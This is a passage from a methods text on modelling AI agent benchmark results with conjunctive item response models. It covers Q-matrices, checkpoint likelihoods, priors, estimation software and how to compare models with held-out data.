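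Some benchmarks record progress within a run. *CodeActionBench* (2026), in which agents write code to control a robot, defines 55 subgoals for its 25 tasks. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) lists others, including AgentQuest, AgentBoard and Odysseys, which grades web tasks with rubrics. But a progress score such as 60% isn't enough to fit a conjunctive model, because the researcher needs to know which parts succeeded.

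| Data | Agents and tasks | Runs of each task per agent | Evidence about components |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's run table | 26 models, 228 tasks | Usually several | None, but includes human times |
| Krsteski and Meyer | 497 agents, 5,230 tasks | 1.2 on average | Task descriptions |
| Ge and colleagues | Four coding benchmarks | Several on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Task text, tests and reference solutions |
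| *APIFlow-Bench* | 19 models, 467 tasks | 5 | Solo subtasks and transcripts |
| *CodeActionBench* | 25 tasks | 75 attempts per agent in total | Subgoal checkpoints |

### Choosing the components

The researcher next decides which components each task needs and enters them in a Q-matrix. Solo subtasks give the most direct evidence because each one measures a single component by itself. However, they begin from a prepared starting point, which can make a component easier or harder than it is within the whole task.

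Checkpoints measure components inside the whole task. Peng and colleagues propose dividing a task into stages before running it and defining each stage by a condition the work must meet, such as passing the integration tests, rather than by a number of tool calls. They also propose starting the agent from each checkpoint, with a fixed record of the environment, the history it can see, the information revealed so far and its remaining budget. Dividing the task into stages is enough to fit the model. Starting the agent from each checkpoint also tests whether it does as well from a prepared start as it does after completing the earlier stages itself.

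Agents don't always pass through checkpoints in order, and they can undo their own work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes that repeated checkpoints can show whether progress continues, stalls or is lost. If agents often break earlier work, keeping it intact should be a separate component. Checkpoints can also overlap. *CodeActionBench* lists some conditions both separately and in combination, and counting the combination as another component would penalise the same failure twice.

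The easiest way to identify a task's demands is to have a language model read the task and rate them. Ge and colleagues had a model grade tasks on 15 features, including how much specialist knowledge a task needs and how easy it is to verify the result. Even consistent ratings can fail to separate components. Huang and colleagues assigned 17 tags to their planning questions before fitting any model, but every question of the same kind got the same tags, so the 1,040 questions have only eight different sets of tags. The four kinds tagged as requiring search are also the only four that lack the tag for verifying a claim, so if those questions are hard, the data can't show which of the two tags is responsible.

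Failed runs can suggest components that nobody had thought of. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs, which averaged 33 steps on a terminal benchmark and 28 on a software benchmark. A researcher who builds a Q-matrix from such runs should test it on different tasks, because components chosen to explain certain failures will fit those failures well.

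If a Q-matrix includes a component that a task doesn't need, the fit can give that component a very low difficulty with little loss. But if it leaves out one that the task does need, failures caused by that component make the listed ones look harder than they are. A designer can avoid both errors by building tasks from known parts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) does this by combining a basic request with a chosen set of skills.

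### Writing the likelihood

When only a run's final outcome is recorded, the likelihood of a success is the product of the required components' success probabilities, and the likelihood of a failure is 1 minus that product.

Checkpoints within a task make it possible to separate failures by component. Suppose a task requires an agent to find a record, calculate a total and write a report, in that order, and the agent's chances of succeeding at these steps are 90%, 60% and 80%, respectively.

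| Result of the run | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at finding | 1 − 0.9 | 10% |
| Finds, then fails at calculating | 0.9 × 0.4 | 36% |
| Calculates, then fails at writing | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 11% |
| Succeeds | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 43% |

A table of final outcomes combines the first three rows into a single 57% chance of failure. With checkpoints, a run provides one success or failure for each component it reaches and no data for the others. Each component then has its own Rasch model, fitted to the runs that reached it.

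Checkpoints make the estimates much more precise. In the example, even if the other two components' chances were known, a run with checkpoints would give about 12 times as much information about finding as a final outcome alone, 1.8 times as much about calculating and 2.8 times as much about writing. When none of the chances is known, one agent's final outcomes on one task can't separate them.

The gain depends on how far the agents get. In *CodeActionBench*, only 89 of 491 failed attempts satisfied a subgoal. The other 402 went wrong early, so they provide little information about later components.

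Solo subtasks enter the likelihood as tasks with one component. To test whether a component is equally hard inside a composite task, the researcher can add a shift:

difficulty in the composite task = solo difficulty + shift

In the example with 40 successes, the chance of writing a correct report rises from 60% alone to 89% in the composite task, a shift of −1.7 logits. The model could fit any data if every component of every task had its own shift, but it would still be testable if each component had a single shift shared by all tasks. This is a proposal, similar to the horizon residual of Peng and colleagues.

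Repeated runs need one more term, because an agent's runs at the same task agree more often than independent runs would. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues treated the four runs in each cell as independent once ability and difficulty were fixed. Nguyen and Fithian instead let each agent–task pair have its own success rate, scattered around the rate that the model predicts:

rate for the pair ~ Beta(P × φ, (1 − P) × φ), where φ = (1 − ρ) / ρ

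P is the predicted rate, the beta distribution describes a random number between 0 and 1, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same pair. When P is 50%, five runs all agree 6% of the time if ρ is 0, 30% if ρ is 0.3 and 59% if ρ is 0.6. When ρ is 0.6, five runs provide about as much information about the predicted rate as 1.5 independent runs, so the fit gives them less weight.

In a conjunctive model, the probability P that an agent completes a task is the product of its probabilities of succeeding at each component. If checkpoints record which components succeeded, the researcher could give each component its own extra variation for each agent–task pair. If an agent reliably finds the record in a particular task but always fails at the calculation, the model would then not treat it as unreliable at both. Nobody appears to have tried this on agent data.

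### Putting length and hard components in one model

Length can enter the same model through the component difficulties:

difficultyₖ = constantₖ + slopeₖ × log₂(human time) + residualₖ

The slope is how much harder a component gets each time the human time doubles. The residual is how much harder the component is in one task than in other tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a version with one difficulty per task and a curve instead of a straight line, and Embretson predicted component difficulties from item features. Using human time to predict several component difficulties at once is a proposal that combines these two ideas. The model should also include a shared effect for each family of similar tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian's does.

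The log-sum-exp formula implies that doubling the number of equally easy steps in a component adds ln 2, or about 0.69 logits, to its difficulty for an agent that usually succeeds. If equal small risks accumulate across steps, the slope should be near 0.69 per doubling, with small residuals. A slope near 0 with large residuals would mean that length explains little of the difficulty and that particular components are hard for other reasons.

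Most fits will probably fall in between, and whether length or the residuals matter more will depend on the range of task lengths. With a slope of 0.69, going from one minute to 16 hours adds 6.9 logits, but going from 30 minutes to two hours adds only 1.4. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 2, two tasks of the same length typically differ by about 2.3 logits. Length would then matter more than the residuals over the full range, but less among tasks of similar length.

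The slope is ambiguous, like any length trend, because long tasks may contain more hard steps as well as more steps. Human times for each stage, rather than for the whole task, would help show whether the difficulty comes from the longest stage.

After fitting the model, the researcher can use the hardest component's share of −ln(P) to measure how much it dominates each task. In the example with chances of 90%, 60% and 80%, the components contribute 0.11, 0.51 and 0.22, so calculating, the hardest component, accounts for 61% of the total. The researcher should report the share with its uncertainty, because picking the largest of several noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the share.

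### Fixing the scales and the labels

Fitting a conjunctive model requires setting a zero point for each component, whereas a Rasch model needs only one. Setting the average ability at each component to zero is enough.

The component labels can also swap between runs of the estimation program. Without a Q-matrix to specify which tasks need finding and which need writing, the model fits exactly as well with finding as component 1 as with finding as component 2. Averaging the estimates from two runs with opposite labels would produce two meaningless abilities.

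Anchors prevent this. Huang and colleagues fixed the difficulty of one kind of question at zero on the last ability. But in a product model, a question with a difficulty of 0 on an ability still requires that ability, because a respondent with an ability of 0 fails on that component half the time. A task that requires only one component is a clearer anchor, which is another reason to include solo subtasks.

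Compensatory models with free weights have a more serious version of this problem. One can replace each ability with a mixture of the abilities and adjust the weights to match without changing the predictions. Using the conjunctive model's Q-matrix to set some weights to zero removes most of that freedom and makes the comparison between the two models fairer.

As in the Rasch model, a task that every agent solves or that no agent solves has no finite best-fitting difficulty. In a conjunctive model, when no agent solves a task, the results also don't show which component caused the failures, unless the task has checkpoints or solo subtasks.

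The cause may also lie in the task or its grading rather than in the agents. In *APIFlow-Bench*, all 19 models failed 18 of the chains in every run. A reference solution passes each of these chains, but the graders check intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention. Such tasks need to be inspected before the conjunctive model is fitted. Failure in every run also doesn't prove that the models can't solve a chain. If each model had a 15% chance of solving it at least once in five runs, all 19 would still fail every run about 5% of the time.

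A researcher who keeps these tasks needs priors for their difficulties and should report how uncertain the results are. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used a Rasch model to estimate that 66 tasks had difficulties above the best agent's ability. When they refitted the model to resampled data, this number ranged from 48 to 78.

### Estimation and software

The simplest approach is to search for the single best set of values, with priors to keep them reasonable. Huang and colleagues did this, starting each conjunctive fit from eight random points and each compensatory fit from only one. They used several starts for the conjunctive fits because the search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. This method is fast but doesn't show whether other component difficulties would fit almost as well.

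Expectation–maximization (EM) considers a range of possible values for some of the unknowns. It repeatedly estimates how plausible each value is, then updates the remaining parameters by averaging over those values, weighted by plausibility. Quadrature computes the average on a grid of points. With 20 points per component, two components need 400 points, three need 8,000 and four need 160,000, so quadrature suits models with few components.

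The smirt function in the R package sirt fits conjunctive, compensatory and variable-compensation models by EM. Its documentation, *Multidimensional Noncompensatory, Compensatory and Partially Compensatory Item Response Model*, also describes an option that replaces the grid with a chosen number of evenly scattered points, such as 1,000. If a fit doesn't converge, it recommends reducing the largest allowed step slightly at each iteration. It also mentions the mirt package, which can fit conjunctive models.

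These programs suit tests with thousands of people and a few dozen questions. They average over people's abilities and estimate each question's difficulties separately. Agent benchmarks usually have few agents and many tasks, so Nguyen and Fithian instead averaged over task difficulties and estimated each agent's ability.

A researcher could get a similar effect from smirt by entering tasks as people and agents as questions. The model depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so swapping their roles and changing their signs leaves the product the same. With three components, smirt would then estimate 78 separate values for 26 agents instead of 684 for 228 tasks. This works only if every task needs every component, because the Q-matrix would now describe the agents. The function also accepts only single successes and failures, and it has no term for correlated runs.

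The full model, with human time, checkpoints and correlated runs, needs a more flexible program. Stan is the natural choice because it lets the researcher write the likelihood directly and fits the model by MCMC. Several chains should start from different points and converge to the same distribution. If they don't, the component labels may have swapped between chains, or the data may not be enough to tell the components apart.

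Variational methods are faster on large tables. Ge and colleagues used them, as did Krsteski and Meyer, who approximated the uncertainty with a separate normal distribution for each parameter. This is risky for a conjunctive model because separate distributions can't represent the conclusion that either finding or writing is hard, but probably not both. Tamano and Mochihashi used a joint normal distribution for each learner's skills, which can at least represent correlation between the skills.

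The researcher should choose priors carefully whichever fitting method they use. Suppose every component has a prior centred on a difficulty of 0 and agents have an average ability of 0. A typical agent then has a prior chance of success of 50% on a task with one component but only 12.5% on a task with three. Centring the three difficulties on −1.35 raises the three-component chance to 50%. Before fitting, the researcher should draw values from each model's priors and check that the models imply similar ranges of success rates.

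### Which models to compare

Comparing only the conjunctive model and a length-based model can't show why one performs better. Fitting a series of models makes the result easier to interpret. The table gives the approximate number of values to estimate in each model for 26 agents, 228 tasks and three components, before priors or a Q-matrix restrict them.

| Model | Values | What a win over the model above would suggest |
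|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 26 | – |
| Logistic in log human time | 27 | The chance of success falls more gradually with length |
| One free difficulty per task | 254 | Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty |
| Compensatory, free weights | 990 | Agents have different strengths |
| Conjunctive | 762 | Strength in one component can't make up for weakness in another |
| Weakest link | 762 | Only the least likely component matters |

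Every model that estimates task difficulties should have the same additions, including the regression on human time, the term for repeated runs and priors of similar strength. The compensatory model must have free weights. Huang and colleagues' comparison is inconclusive because their compensatory model lacked them. The researcher should also fit the conjunctive model with and without checkpoint data and score every model on final outcomes only. Otherwise, an advantage from the extra data could be mistaken for a better rule for combining skills.

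Log loss is a better main score than AUC because it penalises wrong probabilities, not only wrong rankings. When Krsteski and Meyer randomly shuffled the difficulties among their tasks, the AUC was still 61%.

### What to hold out

What a comparison tests depends on which results the researcher holds out.

| Held out | What the fit can still use | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent–task pairs | The agent's other results and other agents' results on the task | How abilities combine |
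| Task families | Human time, the Q-matrix and rated demands | Whether components add to what length predicts |
| Agents | A few results from each new agent | Whether an agent's strengths carry over to other tasks |
| Composite tasks | Results on solo subtasks | Whether the parts predict the whole |

Huang and colleagues held out individual cells and made sure that every question appeared in each round. This is the most direct way to compare additive and multiplicative models, because the models have some data on both the agent and the task. All the runs of an agent-task pair must go into the same group, because METR's runs of a pair have the same outcome so often that leaving one in the training data would reveal most of the others.

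Nguyen and Fithian held out whole task families. In that test, components must predict performance without a difficulty fitted to each task, which will be hard. Krsteski and Meyer predicted the difficulty of new tasks from their text and a language model's uncertainty about them. The rank correlation with fitted difficulty was 0.40 when training included other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 on a benchmark not used in training. Component ratings might do better, but given these figures, a large gain over human time looks unlikely unless the components are carefully chosen.

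A researcher who holds out all of an agent's results has no data from which to estimate its abilities. Ge and colleagues addressed this by modeling an agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and its scaffold's ability, so they could predict results for a new pairing of a model and a scaffold already in the data. For a completely new agent, the researcher could estimate abilities from its results on subtasks attempted separately, or on a random half of its tasks, and then predict the remaining results.

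Holding out all composite tasks is the strictest test of conjunction. *APIFlow-Bench* uses a simple version of this test, multiplying solo rates. A fitted model could improve on that product by sharing evidence between agents, allowing for uncertainty in the solo rates and leaving out subtasks that the chain's grader doesn't require.

The margin between two models also needs an uncertainty estimate, which should come from resampling whole worlds in *APIFlow-Bench*, or whole task families in METR's data, rather than individual runs. In *APIFlow-Bench*, each AI model made 55 runs on the longest chains, but these came from only eleven worlds. Treating the runs as independent would understate the uncertainty by about half.

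### When there are only 26 agents

METR's table has at most 5,928 agent–task pairs. With three components, the conjunctive model has 684 difficulties and 78 abilities to estimate, which leaves about eight pairs per parameter. The estimates for any one task come from 26 agents, most of which either always solve it or never do.

The bigger shortage is of agents with uneven abilities. If agents' abilities on two components vary as much as those of the simulated test-takers, with a correlation of 0.5, only about one agent in 26 will have a gap of 2 logits or more between the two. A more promising plan is to create uneven agents on purpose, for example by removing the search tool from some configurations and giving others a better one. A compensatory model and a conjunctive model would then make different predictions for many of the runs.

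Priors reduce the effective number of unknowns. If the 684 difficulties follow the regression on human time, then three constants, three slopes and three standard deviations describe their general pattern, and a single difficulty departs from it only when the data strongly support it. The Q-matrix removes the difficulties of components a task doesn't need, leaving 456 if the average task needs two of the three. Abilities can also share evidence if each is the sum of a model ability and a scaffold ability. Krsteski and Meyer's 497 agents combine 216 language models with 90 scaffolds, so this would need 306 values per component rather than 497.

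Ge and colleagues first estimated task difficulties, then froze them and predicted them from task features. This worked better for them than estimating everything together. Freezing is harder to justify when each task has several components, because the difficulties from the first stage would be very uncertain and the second stage would ignore that uncertainty.

Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is on each task, but they don't add new kinds of agent. Checkpoints add evidence about separate components. In the three-component example, 100 runs with checkpoints produce 100 results for finding, 90 for calculating and 54 for writing, rather than just 100 final outcomes.

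Simulation can show whether all this is enough before anyone pays for new runs. The researcher keeps the real table's agents, tasks, human times, gaps and numbers of runs, but replaces the outcomes with ones generated by a known model. The smirt documentation includes code that could serve as a starting point. It simulates 2,000 people answering 30 questions, of which ten need only the first ability, ten need only the second and ten need both. Replacing the 2,000 people with 26 agents would make the simulation more realistic.

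The researcher should generate many such tables from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to every table, and count how often the model that generated the table has the lowest held-out log loss. If the compensatory model often wins on conjunctive data, as it did in DeMars's simulations, then its winning on the real table would be weak evidence for it. The same simulations can then show whether adding 20 more agents, a set of solo subtasks, or checkpoints in the existing tasks would most improve the chance of identifying the right model.
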